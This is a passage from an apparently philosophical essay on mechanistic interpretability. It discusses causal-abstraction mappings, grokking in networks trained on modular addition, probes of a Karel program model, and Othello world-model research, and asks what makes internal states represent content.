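A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The tested algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but non-linear mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, which began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer mapping scored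 nearly perfectly from the start of training. The scores of linear mappings rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

### Three ways to limit the mappings

The obvious reply is to allow only linear mappings. The Pythia results give this some support, and there is reason to expect it to work, because later layers can read a linear feature with a single weighted sum but can't as easily read a variable that appears only after ten layers of recoding. However, the restriction can be too strict. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks used a vector's direction to store the symbol and its length to store the symbol's position, so no rotation can separate the two.

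It can also be too lenient. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". Someone adds a unit that records the grammatical gender of the subject, but no other unit uses its output. Let *g* be this unit's value, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let *n* be the value that determines the verb, −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Both nouns are singular, so their activations (*g*, *n*) are (−1, −1) and (1, −1).

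We can also describe the layer by *g* and *n* − *g*, which is an invertible linear recoding. "Man" becomes (−1, 0) and "woman" becomes (1, −2). If we copy the first coordinate from "woman" into the run on "man", we get (1, 0). This means *g* = 1 and *n* = 1, so the model outputs "are". Gender appears to control the verb, though the model never uses it. This happens because changing the first coordinate while holding the second fixed changes both *g*, which separates the inputs but does not affect the output, and *n*, which does affect the output. A pure rotation would not quite produce this result here, because exchanging one rotated coordinate can raise *n* by at most 1, from −1 to 0.

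The experiments had a similar outcome. Rotations didn't consistently make gender control the verb in a Pythia model, but a rotation followed by a linear recoding of just two coordinates did. The paper also proves that rotations can produce such parasite features under stricter conditions.

Their other case is less contrived. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it might store whether to carry a one. Using the same kind of mapping, the authors found two directions that controlled the tens digit as a carry would. But when they removed those directions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at 99.12% on average. Other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a loss, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model's addition didn't depend on the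 two directions they found.

Another reply is to require that the network's states already have the right content for some independent reason. On this view, a state doesn't mean "the right pair matches" merely because a mapping assigns it that role. Geiger and colleagues note that this requirement has to come from outside the interventionist account of explanation, which requires only control and answers to what-if questions. Harding's information condition would help little, because a layer that responds differently to each input carries information about every property of the input. The permissive mappings also appear to satisfy her use condition easily. Some further fact about the network, perhaps its training history, would have to fix the content.

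Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge an explanation by how well it generalises. They accept the permissive definition of implementation but deny that every implementation explains much. If a child who succeeds with shapes and faces really compares two relations, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows once she can tell "up" from "down". Likewise, a mapping fitted to one set of inputs should keep working on others.

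The theorem doesn't guarantee that. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with other names, it scored poorly. However, their non-linear mappings did generalise to new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs. So a held-out test set isn't enough to expose a mapping that contains the answers. The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in some way that the algorithm ignores.

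### Program explanation with a free choice of realisers

The hand-built network passes the program condition on binary inputs, and we can check every case. In the first hidden layer, each pair produces (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), which gives nine patterns for the two pairs. Five patterns realise the property that both pairs show the same relation, and all five lead to "yes". The other four lead to "no", so the property also makes a difference.

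This alone is weak evidence, because any network that solves the task will pass the same test in any layer. The stronger result concerns only *h₃* and *h₄*. In these two units, the property that the right pair differs has two realisers, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both lead to "no" if the left pair matches and "yes" if it differs. Replacing either with (0, 0) reverses the answer. A network can solve the task without having any units like these.

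The result also holds up well against the worry about impossible patterns. No input sets *h₃* and *h₄* both to 1. If we do so ourselves, they are equal and should count as "the right pair matches", but the network treats the pair as different. But copying these units from one binary input to another always gives one of the nine patterns that inputs do produce.

With an unrestricted mapping, the condition is almost worthless. The theorem's construction assigns a meaning to each mixed pattern by looking up the answer that the algorithm needs, so the guarantee holds by definition. Distributed alignment search also fits its mapping to outputs, but it has far less room to store answers because a rotation of 16 units has only 120 adjustable parameters.

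Requiring the mixed patterns to resemble ones that inputs produce would help. This excludes patterns like (9, 5), but it doesn't exclude parasite features. In the example with "man" and "woman", the intervention produced *g* = 1 and *n* = 1, which the model would also compute for "women". We therefore also have to check what else the intervention changed, which in this case was grammatical number as well as gender.

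### Whether structural explanation restores a limit

The present-tense form of structural explanation concerns whether the network handles all the relevant inputs through one mechanism. We can test this in the hand-built network by disconnecting units. Without *h₄*, the network gives wrong answers only for the four inputs whose right pair is (0, 1). Without *h₃* as well, it fails on all eight inputs whose right-pair items differ, but still succeeds on the eight whose right-pair items match. So the network detects a difference in the right pair with two units, one for each order of the items, and later units use only the sum of their outputs.

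The recoded circuit fails a similar test. Disconnecting its gate for the left pair has no effect, because nothing uses that gate's output. The two directions in Llama largely fail the test too. This kind of test doesn't depend on a mapping that supplies the answers, because we remove something and let the rest of the network run as usual.

But the present-tense form also needs a restriction. If any recoded coordinate counts as a mechanism, then the theorem's coordinates are mechanisms, and each seems to handle every input, even though the mapping handles the inputs one at a time, as a lookup table would. To rule this out, we have to define a mechanism by operations the network itself performs, such as taking weighted sums and applying ReLU. This is close to the argument for linear features, so structural explanation gives us a reason for the restriction but doesn't replace it.

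In the historical form of the explanation, a state got its role by tracking sameness during training. This can't be true of a network with random weights, even one with a perfect score, because it hasn't been trained. Researchers should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy and count only the amount by which the trained network does better. In the same-different network, the scores of simpler mappings rose gradually during training, as we would expect if training built the comparisons. The most complex mappings did well from the start, so their success isn't evidence that training built them.

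The history is also more complicated than for a single falsity feature. Suppose the four combinations of matching and differing pairs are equally common, and the network initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. A feature that is active when the right pair matches is active for one combination where the answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". The error signals, −0.5 and +0.5, cancel, so the weight from this feature to the answer doesn't change. For a unit that is active when exactly one pair matches, both error signals are +0.5, so its weight towards "yes" falls. Because "the right pair matches" had no correlation of its own with the correct answer, training could have recruited it only as an input to a later comparison. A historical explanation of such a feature therefore has to include the units that combine it with its counterpart for the left pair.

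## Sums in a network trained on modular addition

Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 57 + 59 is 116, which leaves 3, as four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task and worked out how it produced its answers.

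The network had a single layer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU units. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign. Each of the 113 possible numbers was a separate token, so the input didn't show how large a number was. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the test pairs. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such delayed success "grokking", and Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

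### From numbers to angles

The trained network represents each number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle *wa*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network relies on five frequencies, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

It then combines the two inputs by multiplying their coordinates:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

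sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

At frequency 14, 57 is at 22.3 degrees and 59 is at 111.5 degrees. The first formula gives 0.925 × (−0.367) − 0.379 × 0.930 = −0.692, which is the cosine of 133.8 degrees. The number 3 is also at 133.8 degrees, because angles wrap around after a full turn, just as the sums do. A weighted sum can't multiply two inputs together, but attention can, because it multiplies values from one token by weights that depend on other tokens. Nanda and colleagues therefore located the products in the attention heads and the ReLU units after them.

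Finally, the network scores every candidate answer *c* by

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

This is a weighted sum, because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed for each candidate. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other candidate. If all five frequencies count equally, the scores of three candidates for 57 + 59 are as follows:

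| Frequency | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 alone barely separates 3 from 11, but frequency 35 separates them easily. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 19 and 100, have totals of about 2.6.

The real network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally, but a weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in its scores. The weights from the ReLU units to the scores lie almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers kept only the activations along these directions, the error on held-out pairs halved. When they removed only these directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

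### Whether it answered 3 because the sum is 3

The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the rate of each answer can be measured exactly rather than estimated from a sample. The network answers "3" for nearly all of the 113 pairs whose sum is 3, and gives another answer for nearly all other pairs. The sum's being 3 therefore programs for the answer and makes a difference to it. But a network that had memorised every answer would pass the same test.

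The ten directions provide a better test. The pair (1, 2) shares no token with (57, 59), but at frequency 14 its angles are 44.6 and 89.2 degrees, which also add up to 133.8. Pairs with the same sum have nearly the same values along the ten directions, however much their other activations differ, and removing those values makes the network's answers wrong. We would have no reason to expect this if the network had memorised a table.

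The ten values still don't determine which numbers the network adds. If every token stands for twice its usual number, then "57", "59" and "3" stand for 1, 5 and 6, and the answer is still correct. The same holds for every pair of inputs and any multiplier from 1 to 112. So whether the sum is *3* depends partly on how people use the tokens, as Egan's view of the adder would suggest, but the output is the sum of the inputs on all these readings.

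### Clock and pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this circuit the "clock" and reported another, the "pizza", in networks that add modulo 59. They found the pizza circuit when they made the attention weights constant, so that attention could no longer multiply.

A pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but then it averages the two points. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2. ReLU units can compute absolute values, and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, so the later steps can double this angle to recover the angle of the sum. The score becomes

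|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. If a pizza network used the five frequencies above, the total for the answer 3 would be 3.39 when the inputs are 57 and 59, but 2.42 when they are 1 and 2. In a clock network, the total is 5 in both cases. The correct answer still gets the highest total in a pizza network because the extra factors are never negative.

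The factor becomes zero when the inputs lie opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Several circles can compensate for this, since two numbers opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their pizza network, it answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly, and their clock network answered 100%.

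The clock and pizza algorithms are two ways of realising the same property, so "It answered 3 because the sum is 3" is true of both networks. A present-tense structural explanation has to distinguish them, because it predicts different errors for each when researchers remove circles. According to Zhong and colleagues, strong attention favours the clock, while weaker attention or a wider network favours the pizza.

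*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats these two algorithms as implementations of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, but each frequency still narrows down the candidates. In the table above, frequency 14 leaves both 3 and 11 as candidates, and frequency 35 rules out 11. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

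In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock described by Zhong and colleagues doesn't arise in practice. They examined hundreds of networks, plus a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, the inputs to the ReLU units of one frequency formed the flat disc that averaging produces, and the units responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence on distance as the distinguishing feature of a pizza network.

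This evidence casts doubt on the middle step of Nanda and colleagues' account. If each ReLU unit receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, then attention hasn't already multiplied them, and the ReLU units must do more of the multiplying. The circles at the start and the cosine scores at the end still hold. The published networks also still differ in one way, since the scores for correct answers depended clearly on the distance between the inputs in the pizza network but not in the clock network. I think the number of algorithms depends on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm. The field hasn't settled on one answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents clock and pizza as multiple solutions to the task but also cites the work that unifies them.

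Program explanation doesn't depend on whether all the networks run a single algorithm. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and each used a different set of three or four frequencies. The sum's being 3 would therefore have several realisers even if the algorithm were the same in every network.

Large models may also have a shared mechanism for addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 units in one layer for plain sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. These shared units are the kind of common causal factor that Davies required. They divide into groups that compute in parallel, and each group's result is ambiguous on its own, much as frequency 14 is ambiguous between 3 and 11.

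### From a table to a circuit

Nanda and colleagues used two measurements to track their network's training. For the first, they removed everything except the five key frequencies from the output scores to see how well the circuit did alone. For the second, they removed those frequencies and measured the errors on the training pairs to see how well the network did without the circuit.

During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. As the circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, deleting these frequencies did more and more damage, although the intact network's performance barely changed on either the training or the held-out pairs. The memorised answers faded from epoch 9,400 to about 14,000. Errors on held-out pairs suddenly fell only then, because the remains of the memorised answers had been interfering with the circuit.

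The error signal alone can't explain why the circuit replaced the table, because both fit the training examples and leave almost no error to correct.

### Weight decay as a structuring cause

Training also included weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.1% per epoch. A weight that the error signal didn't restore would halve in about 700 epochs. The table needs weights for thousands of separate pairs, while the circuit uses the same weights for all of them.

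A toy calculation shows why this favours the circuit. Suppose the circuit raises the score of the correct answer by *x* on every training pair, at a cost of *Cx*² in squared weights. The table raises it by *y*, at a cost of *y*² for each of *n* pairs. If every pair needs a total of *m* = *x* + *y*, the cost *Cx*² + *ny*² is lowest when

*y* = *mC*/(*C* + *n*).

If *C* is 500, the circuit adds as much to the weight-decay penalty as 500 entries in the table. The table should then supply about 12% of the total with 3,830 training pairs, but 83% with 100 pairs. The calculation ignores how hard each solution is to find, so it doesn't predict the delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes broadly the same mechanism, in which weight decay strengthens whichever circuit is more efficient, and large datasets make the general one more efficient.

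The experiments mostly fit this account. Without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' network memorised the training pairs and showed no sign of forming the circuit. Weaker decay delayed generalisation to held-out pairs. For addition modulo 53, which has far fewer pairs, the standard decay was too weak to produce generalisation, but five times as much was enough. The network generalised at once when trained on at least 60% of the pairs, and with 20% or less it still hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs.

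*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds evidence from networks in which weight decay was used but apparently blocked. With some learning rules, networks fitted the training pairs but stayed near zero accuracy on the test pairs for 15,000 epochs. These rules don't follow the gradient of the error exactly, so they can maintain weights, despite the decay, along directions that don't affect the training answers. The amount of weight left in these directions separated the successes from the failures in all nine configurations tested.

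Besides weight decay, Nanda and colleagues got the network to generalise with dropout, which switches off random units during training, but not with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights. Others have reported grokking without any explicit penalty and attributed it to instabilities in the optimiser. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) lists further explanations of the delay, including the scale of the starting weights, and treats weight decay as a threshold for the waves to form. The cause of the delay therefore remains open. But Nanda and colleagues did make the comparison that a structural explanation needs. When they removed weight decay and kept the task and architecture the same, the table still determined the network's outputs.

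### What recruitment leaves out

In Dretske's account of recruitment, the rat's brain already had a state that indicated the light. The network started without such a state, so training had to build both the states that track the sum and their connections to the answer. Dretske could perhaps accept this if weak early versions of the waves already tracked the sum slightly and training strengthened them.

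The memorised table is a harder case for Dretske. Suppose (57, 59) was a training pair, and the table had a state that was active only for that pair. This state occurred only when the sum was 3, so in Dretske's sense it indicated that the sum was 3. It also led to the answer "3", and the error signal had strengthened it for doing so. It fits his description of a recruited state as well as anything in the circuit does, yet it lost its role later in training while still indicating the same thing.

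So indication can explain why a state gains control of an output without explaining why that state, rather than another, keeps it. A better explanation is that the circuit's states control the answer because they both tracked the sum on the training pairs and needed less weight to do so than the table. Tracking is still essential to this explanation, because if the researchers had assigned the training answers at random, no general rule would have fitted them, and there would have been no circuit that needed less weight for weight decay to favour.

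The penalty on weights also explains why the network correctly answers about 8,900 pairs that never appeared in training, a case that Dretske's rat does not illustrate. No state could have gained its role by leading to the right answer for any of these pairs, but the solution with the lower penalty reused the same weights for every pair.

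## Game boards and program states in models trained on sequences

The addition network received the two numbers it had to add, but many sequences only imply the situation they describe. A list of chess moves, for example, determines where every piece stands without listing the positions. A model that learns to continue such sequences may track the situation in its activations, or it may rely only on patterns in the text. Researchers have studied which of these happens using programs that steer a simulated robot and the board game Othello.

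### A robot that moves between the lines

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model with 350 million parameters on programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers. The training programs used five commands (move, turnRight, turnLeft, putMarker and pickMarker) and no loops or conditions, so each command leads to exactly one new state.

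Each training text contained five pairs of grids showing the robot's world before and after a program ran, but never the grids in between. The program itself followed, with six to ten commands. The model learned to predict the next token from half a million such texts, and could then write a program when given five new pairs of grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs turned all five starting grids into the right final ones.

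Jin and Rinard recorded the model's activations as it wrote each command and trained probes to read the robot's current direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The combined score for all three was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for the most powerful one. In the second half of training, these scores rose closely in step with the share of correct programs.

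They also probed for states that the program had not yet reached. For the state two commands ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, while assuming that the robot's state would not change scored 75.6%. For the state one command ahead, that assumption scored 83.9% and the probe 79.2%, so the evidence that the model plans ahead is weak.

The scores for the current state could also arise if the activations stored only the starting grid and the commands so far. A powerful probe could learn to carry out the commands itself and report the robot's position correctly, even if the model had never computed it. Jin and Rinard call this explanation the syntactic record hypothesis.

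### Changing what the commands mean

To test the hypothesis, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations unchanged but changed the meanings of the commands. In the "flip" version, turnRight and turnLeft swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, every command changes meaning: turnRight moves the robot forward, move and putMarker turn it left, and turnLeft and pickMarker turn it right. Running the same programs under the new meanings gives new robot states, and they trained new probes to predict these states from the original activations.

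Suppose the robot faces east on an empty grid and the program is move, turnRight, move. Under the ordinary meanings, it ends up one space east and one space south, facing south. Under the adversarial meanings, it turns to face north, moves one space north, and turns to face west. If the activations contain the starting grid and the three commands, a probe can learn either set of meanings in the same way. If they contain only the ordinary result, a probe for the adversarial meanings has to work out the adversarial result from it, which isn't always possible. For instance, adding putMarker to the program doesn't change the robot's position or direction under the ordinary meanings, but turns it left under the adversarial ones.

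The scores for the current state were as follows:

| Probe | Ordinary meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations hold more than a record of the text. The adversarial scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the adversarial task is harder. Normally the two marker commands don't affect the robot's position or direction, but under the adversarial meanings all five commands move or turn it, so even a probe given a perfect record of the text would have more to work out. The flip version avoids this problem because it keeps the number of moves and turns in each program the same. The gap for the flip version is only about 2 to 6 points, but it was absent early in training, when the model wrote very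 repetitive programs, and grew as the programs improved.

The activations may well contain both the record and the robot's state. That would explain why the strongest probe still scored 76.1% on meanings the model had never encountered.

Jin and Rinard changed the meanings given to the probe and left the model's activations alone, so their experiment strengthens the case for Harding's information condition but leaves her use condition open. To apply the program condition, we would need to know whether, for example, nearly all the patterns that register an obstacle ahead lead the model to choose a suitable command. The historical form of structural explanation has a little more support. The training texts contain no intermediate states, so if training produced an internal state that tracks them, it presumably did so because tracking them helped the model predict the commands. But the robot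 scores and the share of correct programs would probably both rise during training even if neither depended on the other.

### Boards inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square.

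In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of squares, such as C4. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they trained another model without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That model's error rate was still only 0.02%.

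Non-linear probes predicted the contents of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7%, while the error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model's predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

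To see why, let *m* be 1 if a square holds a disc of the player to move and −1 if it holds an opponent's disc. Let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then

*c* = *mt*,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives this product in all four cases, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from them, but a non-linear one can. About half the squares are empty on average over a game. A probe that recognised all of these and guessed the other colours would be right about 75% of the time, which is roughly what the linear probes scored.

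This discovery also made the model's internal representation of the board simpler to edit. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc in that representation by adding a direction to the activations in each layer. Judged against the altered board, the model then made an average of 0.10 prediction errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

### "Mine" or "black"

Both descriptions of the board are accurate at any moment, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them, but they differ in which moves they explain.

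Suppose A3 is empty and only the discs on B3 and C3 could make it a legal move. A player can take A3 if B3 holds an opponent's disc and C3 holds one of the player's own. "B3 is yours and C3 is mine" is therefore true in exactly the positions where the model should predict A3, so it programs for that prediction and makes a difference to it. "B3 is white and C3 is black" does neither, because it can also be true on White's turn, when A3 is illegal. Adding "and it is Black's turn" restores the guarantee, but the longer description still fails the absence condition because the model also predicts A3 on White's turn with the colours reversed.

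If researchers looked only at Black's turns, describing discs as "black or white" and as "mine or yours" would both pass every test. Looking at both players' turns favours "mine or yours". The network's organisation fits this result, because some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. "Mine or yours" is the better explanation because the network's predictions follow a rule about whose discs they are, whether or not a linear probe succeeds. This would be true even if the network stored colours and turns separately and combined them later.

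### Whole boards and local rules

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow that hears the moves of many games through a window but can't see the board. If the crow started calling out legal moves, we would conclude that it was keeping track of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models of different designs learned similar board features when trained on Othello. But a network could keep track of the board without a general method for updating it.

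Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network works out the board by combining many rules, each covering a small part of it. Starting from the initial four discs and updating the board after every move could take 60 steps in a row, but the network has only eight layers, and a layer can't use its own result for one move to compute the next. One rule is roughly that if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule uses whether B4 and C4 are occupied as a proxy for who owns the discs there, so it fails when either disc has the wrong owner, and later layers have to correct the result.

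They found a similar arrangement for choosing moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. Single units in the fifth to seventh layers detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly, and each of these units responded to patterns that allow one particular move.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find short rules about the board that accounted for most of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 units they examined in one layer. They then took two patterns that make the same move legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the units for one of them. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions with the other. In most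 positions the probability didn't fall nearly that far, so other parts of the network must contribute to the same predictions.

One reader of Lin and colleagues' post objected that separate checks can still amount to an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and if a short instruction can generate them all, performing them in parallel merely hides the algorithm. This is a fair point about how to describe the network from outside, but it gives no reason to think that the network contains the short instruction, or that damaging one check would affect the others.

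*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) emphasises that whether a move is legal depends on the configuration of the whole board. This is compatible with the findings about local rules. Whether H3 is legal depends only on the lines through H3, but who owns the discs on those lines depends on moves from all over the board. According to Singh and colleagues, the earlier layers build a distributed representation of the board, which the pattern units then use.

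Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, simpler clues may be enough to identify legal moves. But editing the board features in these endgames changed the predictions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network was still using those features.

### Enough of the board

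In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Othello models use the board when learning new tasks. They assigned 0 or 1 at random to each board and trained the models further on a few examples. A model that uses the board should then give the same answer for any two games that reach the same board, and often different answers for different boards.

On a scale where 1 is perfect, Vafa and colleagues' transformer scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no prior Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843. The models were more likely to give the same answer for two different boards if those boards allowed the same moves. When the researchers trained models to output the full board, the predicted board was often wrong but allowed exactly the right legal moves. They suggest that the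 models recover "enough of" the board to predict which moves are legal next.

These results are compatible with the probes' ability to read nearly every square, because a network may contain information that it doesn't readily use for a new task. Further training also changes the weights, so this test measures what a network learns next and can't establish how it produced its earlier moves.

The training data matter as well. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that Vafa and others found in 2024 that a model trained on championship games could predict a move after one sequence but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it usually went on to make an illegal move. The model trained on random games had neither problem. Experts repeat the same openings, so the sequence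 of moves and the resulting board are more closely correlated in their games. The weaker correlation in random games may have favoured features that track the board. But Li and colleagues had only about 140,000 championship games, compared with 20 million random ones, so the amount of data could also explain the difference.

Even the model trained on random games gave some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues found that the total rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and playing a move that only the opponent could make. Cao and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether these differences in the activations have any effect.

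### Separate rules and the two accounts

No legal move puts a disc on an occupied square. Nanda and colleagues worked out from the network's weights the simple way it tracks occupied squares. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares have already been played. After this step, a linear probe can distinguish occupied squares from empty ones with 98.9% accuracy.

The fact that E6 is occupied programs for the network's not predicting E6. The disc may be black or white, and the players may have reached the position in countless ways, but nearly all the resulting activation patterns rule out the move. The program condition requires only that the result be the same, so it can be met even if the network uses a separate rule for each square. But a square's being occupied doesn't guarantee a move anywhere else. A disc on B3 helps to make A3 legal only if it belongs to the opponent and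 the line ends in one of the player's own discs. Being occupied also isn't the difference-maker for E6, because many empty squares are illegal too.

The same reasoning applies to legality. If H3 is legal, one of its patterns must be present, and nearly all of them lead the network to predict H3. "It predicted H3 because H3 was legal" is therefore a good program explanation, although different units respond to different patterns.

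It is much weaker as a present-tense structural explanation. Singh and colleagues could damage the prediction of a move along a diagonal while largely sparing the same move along a row. This resembles the speaker in Evans's example who has learned each sentence separately and can lose them one at a time. The contents of a single square are a better candidate for a common factor. If G4 changes owner, every move whose line passes through it can be affected. After Singh and colleagues removed the directions that a linear probe used to read a square, a newly trained probe did no better than chance. The pattern units therefore seem to share one linear representation of the square rather than each having a copy. Occupied squares are an intermediate case, because each has its own direction but the same first-layer heads supply the information for all of them.

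The historical form of explanation cannot settle whether the feature for an occupied square represents a fact about the board or a fact about the text. Apart from the four central squares, which are full from the start, a square is occupied if and only if its name has already appeared in the list of moves. This holds in every legal game, so no training example could have favoured "occupied" over "already named".

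### When a structural correspondence gives a state its content

One proposal is that a network's states represent a board if relations among the states mirror relations on the board. This is a structural correspondence, like the one between a road map and the roads. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that the system must also exploit the correspondence, because almost any structure corresponds to many others.

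The first condition is causal sensitivity, which means later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states. If the shades of the neurons in someone's brain happened to mirror something in the world, they wouldn't represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to those shades. The second is success relevance, which means the system must do better at its task because the correspondence holds. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might affect its behaviour and also happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

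Language models raise a further difficulty because word statistics also mirror the world. If a model's states for colour words have the same pattern of similarities as the colours, the model may be exploiting a correspondence with how people use the words rather than with the colours themselves. It then matters what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, "Warsaw" would be a false answer to a question about the capital but still the most probable next word. Williams takes success to be whatever stabilised the behaviour in the past. For a model trained only on text, that is predicting the next token, but later training on human ratings can also reward true answers.

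A text-trained model could still represent real capitals, since it might use the facts as a step towards predicting text. To test this, Williams proposes changing the activations, once to fit the real capitals more closely and once to fit the word statistics, and comparing the effects on performance. The capitals and the statistics should differ for countries such as Australia, which writers may mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Chen and colleagues found that pushing the activations for cities away from their true coordinates made two models worse at naming the right country. However, they didn't test the fit with word statistics, and they scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text.

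In Othello, the edits show that predictions depend on the states of individual squares. Causal sensitivity requires more, because it concerns relations between states. The pattern units combine squares that lie on a line, so the network's connections reflect the geometry of the board. But this doesn't show that the network uses distances between activation patterns to represent distances between squares.

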